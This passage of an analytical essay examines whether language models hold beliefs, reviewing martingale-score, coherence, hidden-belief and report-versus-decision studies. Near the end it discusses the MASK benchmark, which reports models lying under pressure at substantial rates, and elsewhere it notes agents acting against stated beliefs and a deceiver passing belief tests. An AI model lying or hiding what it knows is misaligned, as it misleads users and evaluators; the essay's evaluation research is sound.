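He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a measurement. For each question, they take a credence b before a step of reasoning and the change Δb after it, and fit a straight line:

Δb = β₀ + β₁b + error.

The score is the slope β₁. If the martingale property holds in the data, the slope is zero on average. A positive slope means that high credences tend to rise compared with low ones, which He and colleagues interpret as belief entrenchment, a tendency to update in favour of one's existing view.

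The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, in three domains. The models forecast answers to questions from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket. They also considered contentious opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue against their views, and decided whether a conference should accept a scientific paper, given its abstract and reviews. Each model was tested with no special instructions, with an instruction to think critically, and with an instruction to argue only for its existing view.

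With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 slopes were positive. They averaged 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView. Each slope is for a single step, so small slopes can add up. At a constant slope of 0.037, a credence that began 20 points above the point where the line predicts no change would be about 29 points above it after ten steps. DeepSeek R1 had the weakest tendency of the six models.

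He and colleagues give an average slope of 0.086 for the conference papers, but the individual slopes they list average 0.057. The higher figure appears to be the average of their absolute values. The signs matter because all three negative slopes came from this domain and from the prompt that told models to argue only for their existing view. If the score measures entrenchment, that prompt should have produced the most positive slopes. When two copies of a model debated each other, the average slope was close to zero for forecasting but about 0.14 for the papers, higher than without debate.

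The credences in this study come from GPT-4o, not from the models that wrote the reasoning traces. GPT-4o read each trace as "an independent third-party observer" and gave its own probability after every step. He et al. chose this method because models' stated confidence and token probabilities are unreliable, and they say that they use the word "belief" loosely. Two human raters scored small samples, and their scores correlated well with GPT-4o's (0.88 and 0.72). But agreement about how convincing a trace is doesn't establish how confident the model that wrote it was.

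The way the judge worked could also create a positive slope. It received all the steps of a trace together and gave a number for each, with instructions to consider only the current and earlier steps. If the later steps still pulled its first number towards the conclusion, that number would be slightly higher when confidence was about to rise and lower when it was about to fall. Higher first numbers would then tend to precede rises in confidence even if the model's own credences had the martingale property.

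Random errors have the opposite effect. If the first measurement happens to be too high, the next will usually be lower, which looks like a change of mind. Let v be the variance of the true first credences, n the variance of the error in measuring them, and β the true slope. If the errors in the two measurements are independent, the slope an investigator can expect to find is

(βv − n) / (v + n).

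With v = 0.04 and n = 0.01, a true slope of zero would appear as −0.2, and a true slope of 0.3 would appear as 0.04. The slopes in He et al. might therefore be too low as well as too high. We can't tell by how much without repeated measurements of the first credence.

### Entrenchment or a timid first estimate

Suppose, though, that an investigator measures every credence perfectly and finds a positive slope. For example, a model might give half of a set of events a credence of 0.6 and the other half 0.4, then move to 0.8 and 0.2 after reasoning. The changes, +0.2 and −0.2, differ by 0.4, and the first credences differ by 0.2, so the slope is 0.4/0.2 = 2. That is far steeper than any slope found by He and colleagues, and it looks like extreme entrenchment.

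But suppose that 80% of the events in the first group occur and 20% of those in the second. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between a probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. Before reasoning, the score is

0.8 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.20,

and the second group gives the same result by symmetry. After reasoning it is

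0.8 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.16.

The model's final credences are perfectly calibrated, and its forecasts have improved. Its first estimates were in the right direction but underconfident, and reasoning corrected them.

If the events had occurred 60% and 40% of the time, the same credences would again have given a slope of 2, but the Brier score would have risen from 0.24 to 0.28. The first estimates would have been right, and reasoning would have made the model overconfident, as the commitment model predicts. Only the outcomes distinguish this case from the previous one.

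The slope can be positive even when the model becomes less sure of a claim it favoured. For example, if its credence in that claim falls from 0.8 to 0.75 and its credence in another claim falls from 0.3 to 0.2, the slope is 0.1.

He and colleagues compared their scores with outcomes. They conclude that entrenchment harms accuracy, because forecasting setups with slopes further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. But the setups also differed in model and prompt, so the comparison doesn't show that the updates themselves did the harm. They also found that individual updates had a small tendency to move towards the truth, which fits overly cautious first estimates at least as well as entrenchment. On r/ChangeMyView, where the slopes for step-by-step reasoning were highest, there are no outcomes to check, so the score can't separate the two explanations.

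An experimenter can avoid this ambiguity by using problems with known correct credences. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, had models play a game with four buttons. One button showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The model pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then said which one was biased. At each point, Bayes' rule gives the exact probability that each button is the biased one. For example, a single red from button A raises its probability from 25% to 0.9/(0.9 + 3 × 0.5), or 37.5%.

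The researchers could therefore calculate how often each model would have won if it had drawn the best conclusion from what it had seen. Extended reasoning reduced the shortfall from that rate by an average of 10.9 percentage points across the eight models tested with and without it. After 15 rounds, the button GPT-5 chose had an average probability of 80% when it reasoned at length and 52% when it did not. This is good evidence that thinking longer about the same observations can bring a model closer to the conclusion they support. But it concerns only which button the model ranked first, and a model with a credence of 0.4 in the best button would make the same choice as one with a credence of 0.95.

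### Probabilities that do not fit together

Both sides of the martingale equation come from the law of total probability, under which P(C) must equal the average of P(C | E_i) weighted by P(E_i). The law also applies at a single moment. Suppose a model assigns rain a probability of 50% overall, 80% if the wind turns, and 40% if it does not. It must then assign a 25% probability to the wind turning. With any other figure, its current credence in rain differs from the one it should expect to have after checking the wind, even before it reasons further.

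*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on this law and found that the most coherent was about 4.5 times as coherent as the least. Some violations persisted. These were specific to particular questions and unrelated to the length of the reasoning, so longer reasoning doesn't seem to fix them. They also tended to occur where the model's probabilities were wrong.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models for the probabilities of related events in stock market data, and measured incoherence as the largest profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the answers. For example, if a model gives a 60% chance that a share will rise and a 50% chance that it will not, a bookie can sell it two tickets, one paying $1 if the share rises and the other paying $1 if it does not, for $1.10 in total, and pay out only $1. The models were substantially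 incoherent, more so when the events had richer logical connections, and irrelevant details in the prompt could raise the guaranteed profit tenfold.

It would be unreasonable to require exact coherence. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that at most 0.21% of the pairs of claims it measured satisfied all the conditions exactly, although small adjustments were usually enough to make the numbers consistent. Hardly any person would pass the exact test either. The tenfold effect of irrelevant details is more damaging to the idea that a model has a settled credence, because a settled credence would not change in response to a detail that has no bearing on the claim. Researchers also often obtain each probability from a separate conversation. Smolin and Wilder's distinction between models and instances implies that two conflicting probabilities may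 then belong to two instances, neither of which is incoherent by itself.

Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, look instead at one context as it grows, which is closer to what happens in a reasoning trace. Most tests of consistency use questions with a single right answer, so a model may change its answer because it has corrected an error or made a new one. Tsujimura and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct, so a model that comes to favour a different option can't be correcting a mistake.

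Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics did, but it also led to more logical failures. Sticking to a view as the text grows and reasoning well from that view seem to be partly separate abilities.

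## Whether an inferred belief predicts what the model decides

We usually attribute beliefs to people to predict what they will do. A doctor who thinks a patient probably has kidney disease will order a test, and will tell a colleague who asks that the disease is likely. If a model's stated probabilities were unrelated to its decisions, they would be a poor record of its beliefs, even if they were consistent with each other. Smolin and Wilder therefore tested whether a single number, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict many different answers a model gives about the same case.

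### One number behind sixteen answers

There were 500 cases in each of three areas, and every case had a yes-or-no unknown. In the medical cases, the model read a patient's profile, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second area, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves, and the unknown was whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it read about two versions of a survey experiment, and the unknown was whether version A would produce the higher average response.

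Nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, answered 16 prompts about each case. Three prompts asked how likely the event was, one as a number, one as a choice of five ranges, and one on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these asked only that question, while the other 12 also told the model when to act by giving a probability threshold, the relative severity of the two possible errors, or the payoffs of a bet.

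The researchers matched these last three versions so that the same choice was right in all three. Suppose a bet wins r points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. Someone with credence z that the patient has the disease expects to gain zr − (1 − z) points, so she should accept if z is at least 1/(r + 1), which is 20% when r = 4. An instruction to screen anyone with at least a 20% chance of the disease should lead to the same decision, as should a statement that a missed case is four times as bad as a needless test.

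The hidden-belief model assumes that each case i has one hidden number z_i between 0 and 1, and that each answer a_ij depends on the case only through that number:

z_i ~ P and a_ij ~ F_j(z_i).

P describes how common the different values of z are, and F_j describes how answers to prompt j vary with z. For the numerical question, F_j is a distribution with z as its mean, so a stated probability is a noisy reading of the hidden number. For a decision, with p_j as the probability that the model acts, the equation is

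log(p_j / (1 − p_j)) = α_j + β_j · log(z / (1 − z)), with β_j greater than 0.

The model's effective threshold is the value of z that makes the right-hand side zero, where the model is equally likely to act or not. A larger β_j makes the switch at the threshold sharper. If the threshold is 0.2 and β_j is 2, a patient with z = 0.1 has a 16% chance of being recommended for screening and a patient with z = 0.3 has a 75% chance. If β_j is 10, the chances are almost 0% and over 99%.

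Smolin and Wilder estimated P and the other parameters separately for each model and area, using about 320 of the 500 cases, and another 80 to decide when to stop fitting. For the remaining 100 or so, they inferred z from some of the answers and predicted the others. In one test they used the three likelihood answers to predict the 13 decisions, and in another they did the reverse.

### Why decisions must rise with the hidden number

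Requiring β_j to be positive lets us interpret z as a belief. Without some restriction, one number could encode almost any behaviour. For example, we could write 13 yes-or-no decisions as the binary digits after the point in a number between 0 and 1. We could then recover every decision from that number, but we couldn't interpret it as a belief about kidney disease.

Decision theory supplies the restriction. Let u(a, y) be the value of taking action a when the state is y, with 1 for acting and 0 for not acting. The advantage of acting is

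z · [u(1,1) − u(0,1)] + (1 − z) · [u(1,0) − u(0,0)].

If screening is better than not screening when the patient is ill, and worse when the patient is well, the first bracket is positive and the second negative, so the advantage of screening grows with z. An agent that chooses somewhat randomly but favours the better option should therefore screen more often at higher values of z. A model that screened patients at z = 0.2 and z = 0.6 but not at z = 0.4 might be perfectly predictable, but no sensible preference combined with a belief of strength z would explain its choices.

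### How well the number predicts

Smolin and Wilder scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, which would be 0.5 by chance. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers. Predictions for weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more flexible curves did not improve the predictions.

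They also predicted kinds of decisions that they had left out when fitting the equations. They fitted the equations on two of the three ways of stating the threshold and predicted answers to the third, or fitted them on two areas and predicted answers in the third, or did both at once. For the best models, the predictions stayed accurate, with AUCs close to 1. This result is more impressive than the first because the researchers could not have adjusted the curves to fit those kinds of decisions.

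For the strongest models, a single stated probability recovered over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of the full set of answers. If the full set gave a concordance of 0.90, the stated probability alone would give at least 0.86. It recovered considerably less for weak models.

Weak models also acted at the wrong thresholds, and the error depended on the wording. They often needed a higher hidden number to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction about costs. Smolin and Wilder still think such models can have degrees of belief, because their decisions rise with the hidden number in every version. On this view, the models have a rough sense of how likely something is but convert it badly into numbers and choices. Their reluctance to bet could also be ordinary risk aversion.

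Concordance compares one case with another, so it can be high even when the model's estimate for a particular case varies between runs. A 70-year-old with diabetes is plainly at greater risk than a healthy 25-year-old. A model whose estimate of the older patient's risk ranged from 30% to 60% across runs would still rank the two correctly every time. Examining that variation requires many runs on the same case.

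### Five traces for each case

The finding mentioned earlier, that the choice of trace accounts for about half of the variation in stated probabilities, comes from a branching experiment. Smolin and Wilder had each of two models reason about each case five times, without asking for a number. They then continued each trace five times, asking for a probability. With 30 cases, that gave 30 × 5 × 5 = 750 probabilities for each model in each area. The method resembles Macar and colleagues' resampling, except that every branch starts from a finished trace.

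A smaller invented example shows how to divide up the variation. Suppose a model writes three traces about one patient and gives three probabilities after each:

| Trace | Stated probabilities | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.4 |

The overall average is 0.3, and the nine answers have a variance of 0.0133. The three averages have a variance of 0.0067, so the choice of trace accounts for half of the total. The other half comes from differences among answers that follow the same trace.

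The averages would differ slightly even if the trace had no influence, because each comes from only a few answers. With five traces and five answers after each, the trace would appear to account for about one-sixth of the variation by chance. The usual calculation of the intraclass correlation, which Smolin and Wilder report, removes this effect, so their typical value of about 0.5 is good evidence that the trace matters. But it doesn't measure how far apart the answers were. The trace could account for half the variation even if all 25 probabilities for a patient lay between 0.29 and 0.31, which is a trivial difference.

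This experiment used five different reasoning traces for the same prompt but didn't control their length, so it can't show that a model's belief changes with its reasoning budget. The main experiment can't show this either, because all 16 prompts told the model to give its reasoning first. The hidden number reflects what a model concludes after some reasoning, and the data include no unreasoned answers such as the quick "yes" about 1,003.

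An experimenter could apply the same method to reasoning budgets. They might ask a model whether each of 500 odd numbers is prime and offer it bets at various odds, once with no reasoning allowed and once with 2,000 tokens of reasoning. If the model's unreasoned answers predicted its unreasoned bets, its quick "yes" about 1,003 would look like a real, if temporary, belief. If the answers didn't predict the bets, the "yes" would look more like a guess. The experimenter could also try to predict the considered answers from the quick ones. If beliefs are relative to the budget, we should expect good predictions within each budget and poor ones between budgets.

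### Who holds the belief

The branching results also bear on which entity we should say has the belief. In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder sampled 20 traces for each case and gave the model all 16 prompts after each one. They inferred the hidden number from some of the answers, then used it to predict other answers that followed either the same trace or a different one. The predictions were fairly accurate across different traces but usually more accurate within the same trace, sometimes by a large margin.

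The first of these findings supports attributing beliefs to the model, meaning the weights. Two runs share only the weights and the question, so those must be why one run's answers predict another's. The second finding supports attributing beliefs to instances, because the trace adds information that the weights and the question don't determine. We can attribute beliefs to both. If a model names Paris in every run, we can predict its answer without referring to a particular run. But we need to consider the reasoning in a particular run to predict the model's vote well when that reasoning has led it to suspect one player of being the werewolf.

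It is awkward to say that an instance changes its mind. Its context grows with every token, so strictly speaking the instance that rules out 13 as a factor of 1,003 is replaced before any instance tries 17. Chalmers's proposal avoids this problem. He argues that when we talk to a language model, we are talking to a virtual entity bound to a conversation-based memory thread, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware running it. A thread continues as its text grows, so it can suspect that 1,003 is prime and later conclude that the number is composite, as a person can.

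Separate conversations are separate threads, much like the session-by-session agents that Goldstein and Levinstein suggest. The branching experiment is a harder case because five continuations of one trace share a past and then give different probabilities. They might be five threads from the start that happened to agree for a while, or one thread that split. The choice hardly matters for predicting answers, since we would use the shared trace either way.

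Another candidate is the persona, a character that a model takes on, which may appear in many conversations and be absent from others with the same weights. Smolin and Wilder mention the idea in connection with work by Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin, among others. In an essay on what he calls LLM psychology, Bryan Wilder asks whether a model that plays several personas is a platform for several agents with different beliefs, or one agent with its own beliefs behind them all. The answer affects what counts as incoherence. If a cautious doctor and a reckless gambler give conflicting probabilities, they simply disagree if they are separate agents, but if one agent is playing both, the conflict may show that it has no settled belief.

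Reasoning can also change a model's persona. Kour and colleagues found that a model asked about its career may first answer as a human would and then, on reflection, answer as an AI. Someone who attributes beliefs to personas would say that a different speaker had taken over and that nobody had changed their mind. That explanation is much less plausible for 1,003, where the trace contains a division that accounts for the new answer.

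### Reports that do not match decisions

Several studies have compared what models report with what they do, and the match is often poor. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, set out two conditions that a reported probability should meet if it is to explain an agent's decisions. One is that decisions should move steadily with the report, as in the hidden-belief model. The other is that the decision should reveal nothing more about the truth once we know the report. In symbols, with a for the action, θ for the true state and P_E for the reported probability,

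a ⊥ θ | P_E.

Suppose a doctor reports a 40% risk for every patient on a ward but treats mainly those who turn out to be ill. Her treatment decisions contain information about who is ill that her reports don't. Yamin and colleagues would say she knows more than she reports. Neither of their conditions requires knowing what the agent values.

The study tested four models, counting GPT-5 at minimal and at high reasoning as two, on diagnosing heart disease and diabetes and on explaining fever and crying in children. Each model could make the diagnosis, rule it out or decline to decide. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decision contained information about the true state that the model's report did not. Adding the decision to the report reduced the error in predicting the true state by an average of only 5% to 6% for the stronger models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama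 4 Scout. The other condition was clearly violated only once.

The comparison between the two GPT-5 settings is a rare test of reasoning effort. The average reduction in error was 6.2% with minimal reasoning and 4.9% with high reasoning. With high reasoning, a more direct measure of the extra information fell in three tasks and rose in the diabetes task. The averages are very uncertain, so the results don't show that more reasoning makes a model's reports match its decisions more closely.

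A decision may contain information that a report lacks because the report is imprecise, rather than because knowledge was hidden. Suppose the doctor's credences for two patients are 0.3 and 0.5, and she rounds both to 0.4 in her report. If she treats only the second patient, her decision reveals a difference that her report doesn't, although she concealed nothing. Any noise in the report has the same effect. When Smolin and Wilder replaced the single report with a number inferred from all 16 answers, the extra information in the decisions was below 5% in relative terms for capable models. But they inferred that number partly from the same decisions, which probably made the extra information look smaller than it was.

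Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found larger mismatches. They asked seven models how confident they were about questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then gave them $100 to bet at the market's odds. Each model bet on the side its stated confidence favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models mostly bet on the other side. Nearly all the models had bet correctly in a simple test with a fair coin, so they were capable of the task.

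A sensible bettor may revise her credence when she sees the market's odds, because they are evidence. This could explain small bets, but not bets against her original credence. Someone with a credence of 0.7 who sees a market price of 0.5 might come down to 0.6, but she should still bet on "yes". Different amounts of reasoning could also explain a mismatch between a model's confidence and its bet. Pal and colleagues obtained some of the confidences by asking for a one-letter reply, but a model may have worked out its bet before placing it. If so, the mismatch need not be a contradiction. In a separate test, models could look up answers to trivia questions if they were unsure. They generally did so more often when their confidence was low, but for some models the connection was close to zero.

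Acting on a belief also takes computation. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separated the cost of a wrong belief from the cost of failing to act on it. Let L(a, p*) be the expected loss from action a when the true probability is p*. Let a* be the best action, â the action the model takes, and a′ the action that its reported belief recommends. Then

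L(â, p*) − L(a*, p*) = [L(a′, p*) − L(a*, p*)] + [L(â, p*) − L(a′, p*)].

The first bracket is the loss due to the belief and the second is the remainder. Suppose that leaving a sick patient untreated has a loss of 7 and treating a healthy one has a loss of 3, so treating is better when the probability of illness is above 0.3. If the true probability is 0.4, the expected loss is 1.8 for treating and 2.8 for not treating. A model that reports 0.2 and then treats the patient has a belief loss of 1 and a remainder of −1. It chose the better action even though its reported belief favored not treating, which suggests that something other than the report guided it.

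On simple problems, GPT-5.5 chose perfectly with medium reasoning but had a large remainder without reasoning. Sun and colleagues then told the model the probability and asked only for the action. Without reasoning, it chose the best action given that probability in 87% to 90% of cases, so it sometimes failed even when it did not have to form a belief. This complicates the proposed experiment on odd numbers, because a model whose quick bets don't match its quick answers may have no quick belief, or may have one but be unable to work out the bet in time. The experimenter would have to check separately whether the model could choose the right bet when given a probability.

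Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied agents that gather evidence before answering in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*. In one task, an agent lifts cups to find a hidden object, and before each action it writes a line naming the cups that are still possible. It was instructed to answer only once the evidence identified the cup. Before further training, when the evidence was insufficient and the agents' own lines still named several possibilities, they answered anyway 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and task. Further training reduced this to 0.1% to 2.2%.

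An agent that writes "cups 2, 4" and then chooses cup 4 is guessing too early, but its choice is consistent with what it wrote. Sin and colleagues also report that when the agents answered, they gave the answer their line named. The line was a better guide to which answer an agent would give than to when it would stop looking. The training rewarded actions and never scored the line, and the agents learned to act on their stated beliefs without those beliefs becoming consistently more accurate over all turns. Similarly, Sun and colleagues found that training a model only on beliefs did not necessarily improve its decisions, and training it only on decisions did not improve its stated beliefs.

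A model's decision whether to answer can also conflict with its stated confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models often give useful confidence figures but still answer when the penalty for a wrong answer is heavy and they would do better to abstain. Even when an agent acts exactly as its stated probabilities recommend, those probabilities can be badly miscalibrated, as *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) points out.

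These mismatches are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model looks up one exact probability and uses it for everything. They fit better with Smolin and Wilder's weaker claim that a shared degree of belief influences many answers and that each answer adds its own errors. The models also differ, since most of those that Pal and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier, and the best results for the hidden number come from much newer ones.

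### Whether successful prediction is enough

Many things without beliefs are predictable. Wilder makes this point and adds that the prediction has to rely on a rational pattern of beliefs and goals. This requirement excludes a pendulum, but perhaps not a hospital's risk calculator. Such a calculator might compute each patient's risk of kidney disease from a formula, print the figure on request, and recommend screening or a bet whenever the figure exceeds the stated threshold. One hidden number would predict all 16 of its answers perfectly, but few people would say that the calculator believes anything about the patient.

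An interpretationist could accept that the calculator has a very thin belief, or could ask for more variety than 16 questions about one unknown. A language model can also explain the disease, notice that a profile is inconsistent and advise the patient's family, and a richer test could check whether the same belief appears in those tasks. The existing test covers only single decisions, and Smolin and Wilder say it should be extended to other tasks. For a dispositionalist, the result is useful but incomplete, because reports, bets and screening decisions are a small part of the pattern that makes up a belief.

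A representationalist will object that the observer infers the number and the model may contain nothing that corresponds to it. Each prompt presents the case anew, so the answers could agree because the same weights process the same profile each time, perhaps through different computations. An experimenter could test this by looking for the inferred number in the activations and then altering it. If the stated probability, the bets and the screening decision all changed together, that would be good reason to think they depend on one internal state.

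A model's stated confidence may predict its decisions well but reflect its readiness to commit to an answer more than its estimate of what is true. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four non-reasoning models answer a question, state their confidence and then decide whether to give the answer to a user. Their confidence was more closely related to that decision than to whether the answer was right. Smolin and Wilder reduce this worry by using decisions with different payoffs, since readiness to commit wouldn't by itself lead a model to accept a bet that wins 19 points and refuse one that wins 2.

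Yamin and colleagues correctly note that passing such a test is closer to a failure to disprove that the model holds the reported belief than to proof that it does. A model that passes behaves just like some roughly rational agent with that belief, but a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass as well.

### Tests for lying

Some tests of honesty depend on attributing a belief correctly. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief and the model intends someone to accept it. In each of about 1,500 examples, a prompt pressures the model to say something false, for instance by asking it to write publicity for a client whom the truth would embarrass. The evaluators separately ask neutral questions to find out what the model believes, and another language model converts all the replies into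 claims that a program can compare.

To infer what a model believes, the evaluators ask the neutral question three times, and for yes-or-no claims they add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, or the model doesn't seem to know, they record that it has no belief and do not count a lie. Ren and colleagues found that many models lied often, including Grok 2 (63%), o3-mini (49%), DeepSeek-R1 (43%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (27%).

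None of these steps ensures that the model reasons as much before the pressured statement as before the neutral answers. Ren and colleagues report only one reasoning setting, which is low effort for o3-mini. Even with the same setting for both prompts, a model may reason at length about a plain factual question and hardly at all when writing publicity. Repeating the neutral question shows only whether the answer is stable under that prompt, and an answer that is very stable after long reasoning can still differ from the one the model gives immediately.

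The error could be large on a question like whether 1,003 is prime. In the earlier hypothetical, the model says it is prime in 90% of runs at a short budget and 3% at a long one. Suppose the model makes its pressured statement at the short budget, the evaluators elicit its belief at the long budget, and the pressure has no effect, so the model isn't trying to mislead anyone. The probability that all three neutral answers are "composite" is 0.97³, or about 91%. If the indirect questions agree, the protocol will falsely record a lie in 0.9 × 0.91, or about 82%, of attempts. If the short budget were used throughout, it would falsely record one in about 7%.

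Evaluators can also miss a lie if they test the model with less reasoning than it used when it lied. For example, a model might work out that 1,003 is composite and then tell a customer that it is prime. If the evaluators ask it a neutral question with zero reasoning tokens, it may well answer "prime", and they would record the lie as an honest mistake.

There is no evidence that mismatches of this kind account for much of the published lie rates. The examples mostly concern established facts, and on such questions quick and considered answers usually agree. The gap between the highest and lowest rates above, those of Grok 2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is far larger than reasoning about a few difficult facts would explain. Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, and its replies agreed with their labels in 84% of cases. That check is less useful for reasoning models,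 because a model may find its mistake while reasoning about the follow-up question. Mismatches would be a bigger problem if evaluators extended the method to claims that a model has to work out, such as whether a piece of code is safe.

Evaluators could reduce the error by asking the neutral questions at both a short and a long budget and recording the tokens used. If the belief differs between the two, they should count a false statement as a lie only when it contradicts the belief found at roughly the budget the model used to produce the statement. They could also branch from the reasoning that preceded the statement and ask the neutral question there. This would keep the same instance, but it would also keep the pressure in the context, so the model might continue the deception in its answer. Sometimes the trace itself is enough to establish whether the model lied. If the model works out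 in its trace that 17 × 59 = 1,003, concludes that 1,003 is composite, and then plans to tell the customer otherwise, that is much better evidence of a lie than its answer to a neutral question in another conversation.
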